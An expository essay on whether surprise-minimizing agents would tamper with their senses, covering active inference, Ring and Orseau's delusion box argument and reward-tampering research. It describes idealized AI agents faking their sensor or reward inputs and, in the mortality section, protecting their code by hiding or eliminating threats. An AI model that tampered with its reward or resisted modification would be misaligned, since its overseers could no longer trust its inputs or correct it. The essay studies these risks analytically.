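# Whether surprise-minimizing agents would tamper with their own sensory evidence

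## Four ways to make sensory input less surprising

The free-energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a theory of how living things, and brains in particular, maintain themselves. It claims that any system that lasts behaves as if it were keeping its sensory input unsurprising, which means typical of the conditions in which that kind of system survives. A fish normally lives in water, so finding itself in air is surprising, and also dangerous. *Active inference*, the part of the theory that deals with behaviour, adds that agents choose actions that make their input fit their model of the world. Researchers have also built simulated agents that work this way.

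A surprise-minimizing agent deals with the world only through its senses, so it could keep its input unsurprising by learning what the world is like, by changing the world to suit its expectations, or by interfering with the senses themselves.

### Surprisal and model evidence

Suppose an agent's only sensor is a thermometer on the wall of its room. The agent expects a reading of 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1, but the thermometer reads 17.

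That expectation comes from a *generative model*, the agent's probabilistic account of how hidden states of the world cause its sensory input. Here the hidden state is the temperature of the room. The model combines a prior, which gives the probability of each room temperature before any reading arrives, with a likelihood, which gives the probability of each reading at a given room temperature. In this example, the prior is centred on 20 degrees with a variance of 0.5, and the thermometer adds noise with a variance of 0.5. The noise is independent of the room temperature, so the two variances add, and the agent expects its readings to have a variance of 1.

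*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an input. For a bell-shaped expectation with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the standard density formula, which Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, uses throughout, gives a reading *x* a surprisal of

$$-\ln p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

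The first term grows with the spread of the expectation, and the second grows with the size of the miss. With σ at 1, the first term is 0.92 and a miss of three degrees adds 4.5, so the reading of 17 has a surprisal of about 5.42 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A reading of exactly 20 would still have a surprisal of 0.92, because even the most likely reading is one of many possible readings. These figures are calculated from probability densities, so they depend on the unit of temperature. In Fahrenheit each would be about 0.59 higher, but the differences between them would be the same.

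In the literature, "surprise" often means surprisal, which is not a feeling. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) prefer "surprisal" in *The free energy principle for action and perception* because "surprise" has caused so much confusion.

*Model evidence* is the probability whose negative logarithm is surprisal. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) defines it as the probability of the data under the generative model, with the hidden states integrated out. Here, that means summing over every room temperature that could have produced the reading. The evidence is about 0.0044 for a reading of 17 degrees and about 0.40 for 20 degrees, ninety times as much. Because a logarithm rises with the number inside it, lowering surprisal always raises model evidence, so minimizing surprisal is the same as maximizing model evidence.

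An agent is *self-evidencing* when it gathers evidence for its own model by explaining the inputs that the model predicts and by bringing them about. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, took the term from Carl Hempel, who used it for explanations that are supported by what they explain. For example, a burglar explains a footprint in the snow, and the footprint is the reason to believe there was a burglar.

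### Free energy and precision

Summing over hidden states is easy with one room and one thermometer. It soon becomes unaffordable elsewhere. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* imagines a taster who must compute the probability of a citrusy aroma under every combination of grape, region, winemaking technique and chemistry. *Free energy* offers a way round the sum. The agent holds an approximate belief *q* about the hidden states *s*, and free energy combines the error in that belief with the surprisal of the input:

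$$F = D_{KL}\left[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid x)\,\right] - \ln p(x)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from the belief that exact Bayesian reasoning would produce. It is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. Buckley and colleagues rearrange the expression so that it depends only on *q* and the generative model. The agent has both, so it doesn't need to know either term separately.

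If the agent sees 17 degrees on the thermometer and keeps its old belief about the room (20 degrees, variance 0.5), its free energy is 10.07 nats. Updating the belief by Bayes' rule to 18.5 degrees, with a variance of 0.25, lowers free energy to 5.42 nats, and revising the belief further can't lower it any more. Buckley and colleagues point out that revising a belief about the current state of the world tightens free energy's bound on surprisal but doesn't change the surprisal itself.

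The new belief is midway between 20 and 17 because the agent gives its prior and its thermometer equal weight. *Precision* is the inverse variance of a signal, and it determines how much weight the signal gets against prior belief. Here the prior and the thermometer both have a precision of 2. If the agent had attributed nine tenths of the total variance to the room and one tenth to the thermometer, its belief would have moved to 17.3. With those shares swapped, it would have moved only to 19.7. The surprisal of the reading is 5.42 in all three cases.

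### The four ways

There are four ways for the agent to bring that figure down.

| What the agent does | Expected reading | Standard deviation | Actual reading | Room temperature | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 1 | 17 | 17 | 5.42 |
| Revises its expectation | 17 | 1 | 17 | 17 | 0.92 |
| Heats the room | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.92 |
| Warms the thermometer bulb | 20 | 1 | 20 | 17 | 0.92 |
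| Treats the thermometer as noisy | 20 | 3 | 17 | 17 | 2.52 |

The agent can learn by revising its expectation to 17 degrees. This doesn't change the surprisal of the reading that has already arrived, but the next reading of 17 degrees will have a surprisal of only 0.92 nats. Bogacz describes a simple animal that does this gradually, adjusting the size of food item it expects a little after each one, so that what it sees becomes "least surprising". The drawback for the agent in the cold room is that a return to 20 degrees would now have a surprisal of 5.42 nats.

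Heating the room is ordinary active inference. Buckley and colleagues simulate a similar case, in which an agent sits on a line near a heat source. It starts at a temperature of 20, and its model predicts that it will settle at 4. The simulation first holds the agent still. Once the agent can move, it travels to where the temperature is 4, which lowers its free energy further than inference alone could. The value 4 is both a prediction and a goal. In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) propose the word "expectance" to cover both, since the mathematics treats them alike. We say that the agent updated a prediction if it removes a mismatch by changing internally, and that it acted on an intention if it does so by changing the world.

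The agent can cup a hand around the thermometer's bulb, so that the thermometer reads 20 while the room stays at 17. This is *sensory tampering*, which means changing the link between the world and the agent's input instead of the part of the world that the input measures. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar problem in agents that learn from rewards, where the agent interferes with the input to its reward function so that the reward is based on inaccurate information about the underlying state.

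The remaining option is for the agent to treat its instrument as less precise. If it widens its standard deviation to 3, a three-degree error becomes less surprising. Bogacz gives a rule for learning the noise variance, which settles when the variance equals the average squared error. For a three-degree error, that means a standard deviation of exactly 3, which gives this reading a surprisal of 2.52, the lowest possible while the expectation stays at 20. The wider standard deviation also makes accurate readings more surprising. A reading of exactly 20 would now have a surprisal of 2.02 instead of 0.92.

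### Why the room and the bulb look alike

Heating the room and warming the thermometer bulb give the same surprisal, because the formula uses only the reading, the expected reading and the spread, not the temperature of the room. Nobody can tell from the surprisal alone which of the two the agent did.

The rule that drives action in the simulation by Buckley and colleagues has the same gap. The agent adjusts its action *a* at a rate proportional to

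$$-\frac{d\varphi}{da}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial \varphi}$$

where φ is the sensory input and *E* is their approximation to free energy. The first factor is how the input responds to the action, and the second is how free energy responds to the input. Any action that moves the input the right way will do. Their agent moves honestly to a cooler spot because moving is the only thing it can do. Powers, in *An Introduction to Perceptual Control Theory*, makes the point about control systems in general: such a system "knows" only what it senses. And when *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) describes agents that "author their own sensorium", and connects this to the way organisms build their own niches, the phrase fits a bird lining its nest. It fits a hand round a thermometer bulb equally well.

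Hohwy encounters the same difficulty as a problem about knowledge. If someone suggests that hoaxers made the footprint in the snow, we can't answer by appealing to our belief in a burglar, however well it explains the footprint, because the footprint is our evidence for that belief. We would need independent evidence. Hohwy adds that a brain taken as a whole has none, since all its evidence arrives through the senses.

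An agent with several senses, though, can check one against another. If an agent has a second thermometer of the same quality on the opposite wall, and its model doesn't include the possibility of warmed bulbs, the joint surprisal when both thermometers read 17 is 7.69 nats. Heating the room brings both readings to 20 and lowers the surprisal to 1.69. Warming one bulb leaves it at 7.69, because a disagreement between the thermometers is as improbable under the model as two low readings. (The tie is exact because of the equal variances chosen above; with more accurate thermometers, warming one bulb increases the surprisal.) A second sense can therefore make partial tampering useless, but an agent that warms both bulbs still reaches 1.69 nats in a cold room.

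### Chosen tampering and misweighted inference

An agent can come to believe that a cold room is warm without touching the thermometer. If its prior variance stays at 0.5 and the noise it attributes to the thermometer rises until the total standard deviation is 3, the reading of 17 hardly moves its belief, which settles at about 19.8 degrees. Buckley and colleagues show a milder case in their simulation. While the agent cannot move, it infers the local temperature correctly if it has much more confidence in its senses than in its model, but with equal confidence in both, its estimate falls between the temperature it senses and the temperature it desires.

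The agent has combined an unaltered reading with a prior, using weights that may or may not match the thermometer's reliability. If the thermometer is unreliable, discounting it is correct, and Hohwy notes that fitting a model closely to noisy samples would be a mistake. If the thermometer is reliable, the agent has made an unintended error, *misweighted inference*. From outside this resembles wishful thinking, but it isn't sensory tampering as meant here. To tamper, the agent must select an action from several available because of what it predicts the action will do to its input.

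The border between tampering and faulty calibration is not perfectly sharp. Hohwy's forthcoming book *The self-evidencing agent* treats precision as something agents control, with attention as one result. An agent that turned down its thermometer's precision in order to stop being surprised would be closer to one that put its hand on the bulb than to one with a faulty calibration. Wrong precision weights alone would not be enough to show that an agent had done this.

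Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different claims. The formal argument about the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them, concerns chosen tampering. Simulated agents can also show chosen tampering when their designers give them access to a sensor they can corrupt. Laboratory work on hallucination and clinical work on delusion mostly concern how heavily the brain weights prior beliefs against sensory input. Evidence that a patient's prior beliefs overpower the senses does not by itself show that the patient's brain has chosen to deceive itself.

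### What a yes and a no would require

A surprise-minimizing agent would tamper with its sensory evidence only if it could alter both its sensor and the world, its model predicted the effects of each action, and it ranked tampering above the honest alternatives because of the inputs it expected. The tie in the table does not meet that last condition, but any small penalty for effort would break the tie in favour of warming the bulb, which takes less effort than heating the room. Later consequences could favour heating the room instead, if the cold eventually showed up in some other input. The table leaves these out because it scores a single reading, whereas agents in active inference choose actions by expected free energy, a forward-looking score that counts preferred outcomes and expected uncertainty. An old objection to the theory is that such an agent should withdraw to a dark, quiet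 room, but this would not be tampering, because the agent would be avoiding input without falsifying any.

A surprise-minimizing agent counts as refusing to tamper only if it could tamper, its model correctly predicts that tampering would produce the expected reading, and it still declines because of how it scores its options. An agent that leaves its sensor alone because it cannot reach it is not evidence either way. An agent might decline because it expects, and so seeks, a warm room rather than a thermometer reading of 20. If its model included the hand warming the thermometer's bulb, it would know that the room was no warmer. The claim that surprise minimizers in general would not tamper has to hold for every such agent, however its designer or evolution set its expectations, so one clear case of an agent choosing to tamper would refute it.

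## The delusion box: a formal argument

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask which of four idealized agents would use a delusion box if they had one. They argue that three would, including the one closest to a surprise minimizer, whose only aim is to predict its next input correctly. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge.

### A universal agent with a box on its senses

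All four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to collect reward in an unknown environment. The agent outputs an action *a*, the environment returns an observation *o*, and the record of these exchanges is the history *h*. The agent assumes that the environment is a computer program *q*, but doesn't know which one. It gives every candidate program a prior weight ρ(q) and drops any program whose output disagrees with an observation.

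The weights of the surviving candidates add up to ρ(h), the model evidence for a whole history instead of one thermometer reading. Its negative logarithm is the total surprisal of everything the agent has observed. AIXI itself gives a program of |q| bits a weight of 2<sup>−|q|</sup>, so it favours short programs.

To choose an action, the agent looks ahead through every possible future:

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

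$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}v_t(ha)$$

The first line gives the value of an action, which is the average value of the histories that might follow it. The second line gives the value of a history, which is its utility *u* times a weight *w* that depends on how far ahead the history lies, plus the value of the best next action. Each agent takes the action with the highest value. The four agents differ only in *u* and *w*.

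| Agent | What earns utility | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal, between 0 and 1, inside each observation | Equal up to a fixed horizon |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once | Halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Equal up to a fixed horizon |
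| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), so the less probable the history, the better | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead |

Ring and Orseau then split the environment into an inner environment, which produces an output, and the delusion box, which applies a function *d* to that output before the agent receives it. Each action also has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The box starts out running the identity function, which changes nothing, and the inner environment can't access the box's program.

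Because *d* acts on the whole observation, the box can alter every sensor's reading at once. A second sensor, which exposed partial tampering in the cold room, therefore gives no protection here.

The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to find this out and has become as confident that a box exists as their argument requires.

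### Reward and goals

Statement 1 is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box, because it can program the box to replace every reward signal with 1, the maximum.

Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using the box. If it tries the box, it expects at least *p*, because it gets 1 if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), because at best a world without a box would pay it the full reward of 1. It therefore uses the box no later than when

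$$p > pr+(1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 without the box uses it once *p* exceeds 0.67. An agent that expects 0.9 has less to gain, so *p* must exceed 0.91 before it uses the box.

These are upper limits, and the agent may switch at a lower *p*. Suppose it expects the same *r* from honest work whether or not a box exists, and nothing from a failed attempt at the box. It then switches when *p* exceeds *r*, which is 0.5 in the first example. If it loses no reward by trying and failing, it switches if there is any chance that the box exists. According to the discussion site LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before the delusion box was proposed that AIXI, a reward agent, would find ways to control its reward channel.

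Statement 2 extends the conclusion to the goal-seeking agent, whose utility function depends only on whether its observations satisfy the goal. If the shortest satisfying string of observations takes *n* steps, and reaching the goal without the box takes *l* steps, the agent will use the box no later than when *p* exceeds 2<sup>*n*−*l*</sup>. With a string of three observations and a ten-step route without the box, that threshold is 1 in 128. It is this low because each step of delay halves the goal's value to the agent, and the box saves seven steps.

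### The prediction-seeking agent

Statement 3 concerns the agent that earns 1 for every correct prediction. At each step it predicts the observation to which its surviving programs give the most weight. If each observation is a single bit, a wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the surviving programs' total weight. The true program, whose initial weight is ρ(q), always survives, so the agent can make at most about −log₂ ρ(q) errors in total. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to specify, the limit is about 1,000 errors.

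The box lets the agent learn to predict its observations with fewer errors. Suppose the agent programs it to output zeros forever. Every world that contains a box now produces the same observations, so the agent no longer needs to know which of those worlds it inhabits. If all the worlds with boxes together have a prior weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, the agent can learn to predict correctly after about 20 errors instead of 1,000. Ring and Orseau conclude that once more than half of the surviving weight lies on worlds with boxes, the agent will immediately program the box to replace the inner environment's output, which might cause errors, with a predictable sequence.

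One step in this argument is not rigorous. Worlds with boxes agree about the next observation only while the box runs a fixed program. While the agent is still discovering the box, these worlds disagree about everything the inner environment might do, and their combined weight does not limit the errors the agent makes in discovering it. The argument is stronger as an account of what the agent does after finding the box than of how the agent finds it.

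The prediction seeker counts correct guesses, whereas a surprise minimizer adds up surprisal, but the box does better on both measures. In the example, an agent that observes honestly could accumulate up to 1,000 bits of surprisal (693 nats) as it works out which world it lives in. If the box had output zeros from the first step, the total could never exceed 20 bits (14 nats). An idealized agent that minimized only this total, and knew how to work the box, would have every reason to use it.

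A prediction seeker still differs from the agent in the cold room, which expected 20 degrees and would have programmed the box to show 20. The prediction seeker learns to expect whatever the box supplies, so a thermometer stuck at 3 would suit it just as well. It can therefore choose whichever sequence is easiest to predict. An active inference agent with fixed prior preferences has less freedom about what to fake, but this alone gives it no reason to avoid faking.

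In a deterministic world of 1,000 bits, the delusion box saves the prediction seeker at most about 1,000 errors over its whole life. If the agent looks a million steps ahead, that is 0.1% of its possible utility, and an agent that has already worked out its world gains nothing. Ring and Orseau's conclusion holds because the agent loses nothing by using the box, so even a tiny gain is reason enough to use it. Noise would make the gain much larger. If the sensor reports a fair coin toss at every step, an agent that doesn't use the box will be wrong half the time however much it learns, while the box would make it right every time.

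Using the box also blinds the prediction-seeking agent, but it need not blind the reinforcement-learning agent. The reinforcement-learning agent observes a reward signal along with other information about the world, and it can overwrite the reward while letting the rest through. It would still see a cold room and an unfinished task. The prediction-seeking agent has to predict the entire observation, so any part it lets through can cause an error. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information. They find the self-blinding of the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents closer to the human case.

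### Why the knowledge seeker stays out

The knowledge-seeking agent aims instead to maximize surprisal. Its utility is −ρ(h), so it seeks the least probable history, which means ruling out as many candidate programs as it can.

A knowledge seeker can't use the box to rule out any world that contains one, because all such worlds predict the result equally well, however the agent programs the box. In the example above, the surviving weight therefore can't fall below 2<sup>−20</sup>, whereas honest observation can reduce it towards 2<sup>−1000</sup>, the weight of the true program. A knowledge seeker thus avoids the box because of the same inequality that leads a prediction seeker to use it. Ring and Orseau describe the argument for Statement 4 as essentially the reverse of the one for Statement 3.

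All four utility functions take only the history as input, not the state of the world. Three of the agents tamper and one does not, so depending on the senses can't by itself explain the tampering. Whether an agent tampers depends on whether the box can supply what its utility function measures. The box can supply high rewards, signs of success and correct predictions, but not information about the inner environment, because the agent wrote the program that replaced that information.

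Statement 4 says that an agent that already knows the true environment won't use the box *consistently*, though it might use it occasionally. The statement doesn't cover an agent that has to learn the environment, though Ring and Orseau expect it to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the conditions that the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and that the agent cannot predict the inner environment. If the first condition fails, the agent could program the box to produce noise, which is very improbable input.

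### When the agent can die

So far, using the box carries no risk for the agents, because nothing in the environment can damage them. Ring and Orseau next place each agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An external computer of unlimited speed still runs the code. Each action now also includes the agent's proposal for its next program, and each observation includes the program the environment returned.

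For comparison, a *survival agent* earns 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Statement 5 is that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. In the example given, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent considers this pattern likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it would never find out if the environment later stopped deleting its program.

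Statement 6 is that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for this in a simple special case, where the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes action 0 and makes the box output 0. The agent leaves part of its observation unaltered, so it can still read everything the inner environment emits, including the true reward. It sets its reward to 1 as long as its code is intact, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton replaces it. Reward therefore matches survival at every step, so the two agents have the same utility and, given the same horizon, choose the same actions.

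With a working delusion box, the reinforcement-learning agent receives the maximum reward at every step, so only the loss of its code could lower its total. It has no separate desire to live. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a contrasting thought experiment, in which an agent can earn a higher reward than it could get any other way by making itself unable to take anything but a default action. A utility maximizer would accept, but no such offer could increase the reward of the agent with the delusion box.

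Ring and Orseau see at least two likely outcomes for the goal seeker. It might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to satisfy its goal. Or it might pursue the goal in the inner environment without using the box to deceive itself. If that is dangerous, it may choose the box instead.

The prediction seeker has a harder problem. In its special case, the simpleton makes the box pass the inner environment's output through unchanged, so an agent that loses its code faces a complex world and makes many errors. Like the survival agent, it therefore has a strong reason to protect its code. To do that it must learn what threatens it, but learning means receiving input it can't yet predict, and each surprise lowers its utility. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma", and they suspect that the agent will find the box appealing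 anyway.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead and would predict correctly only half the time if it lost its code at the start. If it stays blind and has a 10 percent chance of losing its code, it expects 950 correct predictions. If looking around causes 30 errors but removes the danger, it expects 970, so it looks. If the chance of losing its code were only 4 percent, it would expect 980 by staying blind, so it would not look.

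The box need not blind the agent completely, though. It computes a function of what the inner environment emits, so the agent could program it to output 1 at a sign of danger and 0 otherwise. If this alarm sounded once in a hundred steps, it would cause at most one error per hundred predictions. The agent would first have to learn what danger looks like, and it would make other errors while learning. After that, a prediction seeker could spend most of its life in the box and still have some warning of threats.

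Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeking agent does not turn into a survival agent. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a related agent that earns a utility of 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. This agent needs its code intact, since a modified agent receives a predictable 0. But staying intact doesn't guarantee any surprises, so the agent can survive without earning utility. The threat of death makes a knowledge seeker more cautious but doesn't remove its reason to deal with the real environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

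### How much the argument proves

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they could. Hibbard (2011) also notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments are mathematical in form but are not complete proofs. The arguments for Statements 1 and 2 compare the value of using the box with the value of leaving it alone, and a reader can check the inequalities. The argument for Statement 3 is weaker because it compares numbers of errors without calculating the two values.

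The statements also assume that the agent has found the box. Ring and Orseau expect their learning agents to end up behaving like agents that know the true environment, "as for AIXI". That expectation is shaky, because Orseau reports in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that AIXI itself can settle into suboptimal behaviour. The survival agent that never retries action 0 shows how this can happen. An agent that stopped exploring too early might never discover the box, and would then leave its senses alone only because it didn't know about the box.

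Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a more recent reason to be cautious about what such agents learn. AIXI models itself as standing outside its environment. The most direct fix is to have it predict its own actions as well as its inputs. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an adversary who picks the actions can keep this variant from learning an environment that just returns each action as the next input. A normalized version of its predictions does learn deterministic environments. Nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever produce the bad sequence of actions. The results show that an idealized learner can miss even a very simple regularity. They don't concern the delusion box itself, but Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has already learned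 about the box.

No computer could run any of the four agents exactly. Ring and Orseau defend this idealization by arguing that only an incomputable agent can be sure to find the best strategy. Their argument can therefore show what an agent with unlimited intelligence would do under a given utility function. A limited agent might miss the box, misjudge its effects or lack the foresight to use it, and their argument gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

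The most consequential assumption is that using the box carries no penalty or risk. Suppose using it reduces the reinforcement-learning agent's reward by *c* at each step. The threshold becomes 1/(2 − *r* − *c*). For an agent that expects 0.9 without the box, a penalty of 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.91 to 0.95, and a penalty of 0.1 removes the advantage altogether, even if the agent is certain that the box exists. An even smaller penalty would make a prediction seeker give up the box if it had nearly finished learning a deterministic world, because it would have few errors left to avoid. Mortality reintroduces one drawback, but the special cases leave out others, such as the effort of running the box or the chance that it breaks.

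Hibbard mainly objects that the knowledge seeker's utility function is too specialized to help with agents built for other purposes. He proposes basing utility on a learned model of the environment instead of on raw observations. The prediction seeker is similarly limited as a model of living things, because its utility depends only on accuracy, whereas expected free energy also includes preferences and uncertainty. The argument gives good reason to think that an agent pursuing only predictable input would tamper if it had a perfect delusion box that takes no effort to use. It doesn't settle whether adding preferences and uncertainty would change that choice.

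### Noise and the repaired knowledge seeker

The knowledge seeker avoids the box, but it has a weakness of its own. Ring and Orseau describe it as choosing actions that maximize the entropy of its inputs, where entropy means average surprisal. For an agent that is unsure which environment *q* it is in, that entropy has two sources:

$$H(o\mid a)=I(o;q\mid a)+\mathbb{E}_q\left[H(o\mid q,a)\right]$$

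The first term is *information gain*, which is how much the agent expects to learn about its environment from the observation. The second is the randomness that would remain in the observation if the agent knew the environment perfectly. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) uses this identity to show that an agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations pursues both.

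An agent is choosing between two screens. It thinks two environments are equally likely, and the first screen would show green in one and red in the other. That observation has one bit of entropy, all of which is information about which environment the agent is in. The second screen shows eight dots, each of which is randomly black or white at every step, with equal probability in both environments. It has eight bits of entropy but carries no information about the environment. An entropy maximizer chooses the dots and keeps watching them, because they never become more predictable.

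In a deterministic environment the second term is zero, so entropy equals information gain and, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, the two kinds of knowledge seeker coincide. The flaw therefore does no harm in Ring and Orseau's setting, where every candidate environment is a deterministic program. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that when environments can be random, noise distracts the entropy seeker from telling them apart.

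In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed the agent by giving it utility only for the first term. The resulting agent, KL-KSA, maximizes the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs about the environment after an observation and its beliefs before. The dots don't change those beliefs, so KL-KSA gets no utility from them and looks at the coloured screen instead. Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of even actions it does not take. It also avoids actions that lead into traps it can't escape.

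The repair also deals with a box that can generate noise. Such a box could satisfy an entropy seeker indefinitely. But once KL-KSA understood how the box worked, the box's output, random or constant, would give it no further information about the inner environment. A box that the agent could never switch off would be even worse, because it would end the agent's learning.

*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* considers an agent that chooses actions to maximize the expected log-probability of its future observations under a distribution of desired ones. This is equivalent to matching the desired distribution while minimizing the entropy of the observations. Rearranging the entropy equation shows that both noise and information reduce this agent's utility. A delusion box with a constant, desired output removes both.

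The mathematics of active inference does not require an agent to have that objective. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) expresses KL-KSA's information gain in the same formal framework as active inference, as one of several motivations a designer could give an agent. Two agents with the same model of the world and access to the box could therefore make opposite choices, because one loses utility when it learns something and the other gains it.

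## Wireheading arguments about reinforcement learners

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. The current stimulated what researchers later called the brain's pleasure centre. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the rats soon became addicted to pressing the bar and even forgot to eat and sleep. The term *wireheading*, which comes from the wire in the brain, means obtaining a reward signal directly, without doing what the signal is meant to reward.

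In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the wireheaded rats when the agent is a reinforcement learner. In each case, an action raises the reward directly. He finds no precise analogy for agents without a reward signal, though he thinks the box naturally extends the idea to them. A surprise minimizer has no reward signal, so the arguments about reward apply to it only where they don't depend on anything specific to reward.

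### The general argument

Suppose an agent takes whichever action it expects to bring the most reward. The physical process that delivers the reward is part of the world the agent acts on. If the agent can reach that process and predict the effect of interfering with it, it will interfere whenever it expects that to bring more reward than doing the task.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of an action *a* to such an agent as

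$$V_{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,r$$

where *B* stands for the agent's own predictions, first of the state *s* that the action will lead to and then of the reward *r* it will receive in that state. Their example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it expects to win 70 percent of its games and never draws, honest play is worth 0.4 to it. Altering its sensor so that it always reports a win is worth 1. A moderately intelligent program would not think of this and would simply try to win.

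Arbital's *Environmental goals* extends the argument from agents with a reward button to any agent whose goals are simple functions of its direct inputs. In its example, designers want an agent to put an apricot on a plate, and they assume that only a real apricot can effectively produce the input the agent seeks. A more capable agent would find other ways to produce that input.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

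In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The reward function is usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent can rewrite the program or give it false information.

They analyse both with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. For example, an agent might earn reward when a thermometer reads 20 degrees. If it turns on the heating, the arrows run from its action to the room temperature, then to the reading, then to the reward. If it cups the thermometer's bulb, the path runs from the action to the link between room temperature and reading, then to the reading and the reward, bypassing the room temperature. If it rewrites the program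 to give reward at 17 degrees, the path runs from the action to the reward function, then to the reward.

An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee a motive, because the influence along it might be zero or might lower the reward.

Only cupping the bulb is sensory tampering. Everitt and his colleagues class the rat experiments that gave wireheading its name as reward function tampering, because the current acted on the reward itself and did not change what the animals saw or heard.

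In a small grid world, an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. One version has floor tiles that switch the reward for each object between +1 and −1. An ordinary reward maximizer does best by setting both rewards to +1 and then collecting both kinds of object. In another version, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

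An agent that tapes over its camera can no longer see where it is going. This loss of information weakens the motive to tamper when the agent and the reward function share one stream of observations. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool that camera and still see. A surprise minimizer, like Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker, would have to falsify the observations it uses to choose its actions.

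Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested stopping agents from rewriting their reward functions by having them judge every possible future by their current reward function. An agent that currently values diamonds would then gain nothing by changing its reward function to reward rocks too. This doesn't protect against fake diamonds, which can produce reward under the current function as easily as under any later one.

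### An agent that has to work out its goal

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts with an agent that doesn't yet know what its reward stands for. Cohen describes the paper's thought experiment in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result. Nobody can give the agent a finished model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

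The agent's reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number in front of the camera, and both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. To tell them apart, the agent could hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The camera reads the card and the reward rises to 1, which favours the camera hypothesis. No observation can refute that hypothesis, because every reward the agent has received came through the camera. The agent then has a reason to keep the card there.

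The argument rests on six assumptions about the agent and its situation.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as a person does | It never thinks of the camera |
| It plans rationally, weighing the cost of an experiment against what it could learn | It copies people or follows habits instead of planning |
| It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis | Designers find a way to build one in |
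| Testing the hypotheses is cheap | A failed test could be disastrous |
| With a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | It has only a few, harmless actions |
| It can probably beat weaker opponents whenever winning is possible | Its opponents have left it no way to win |

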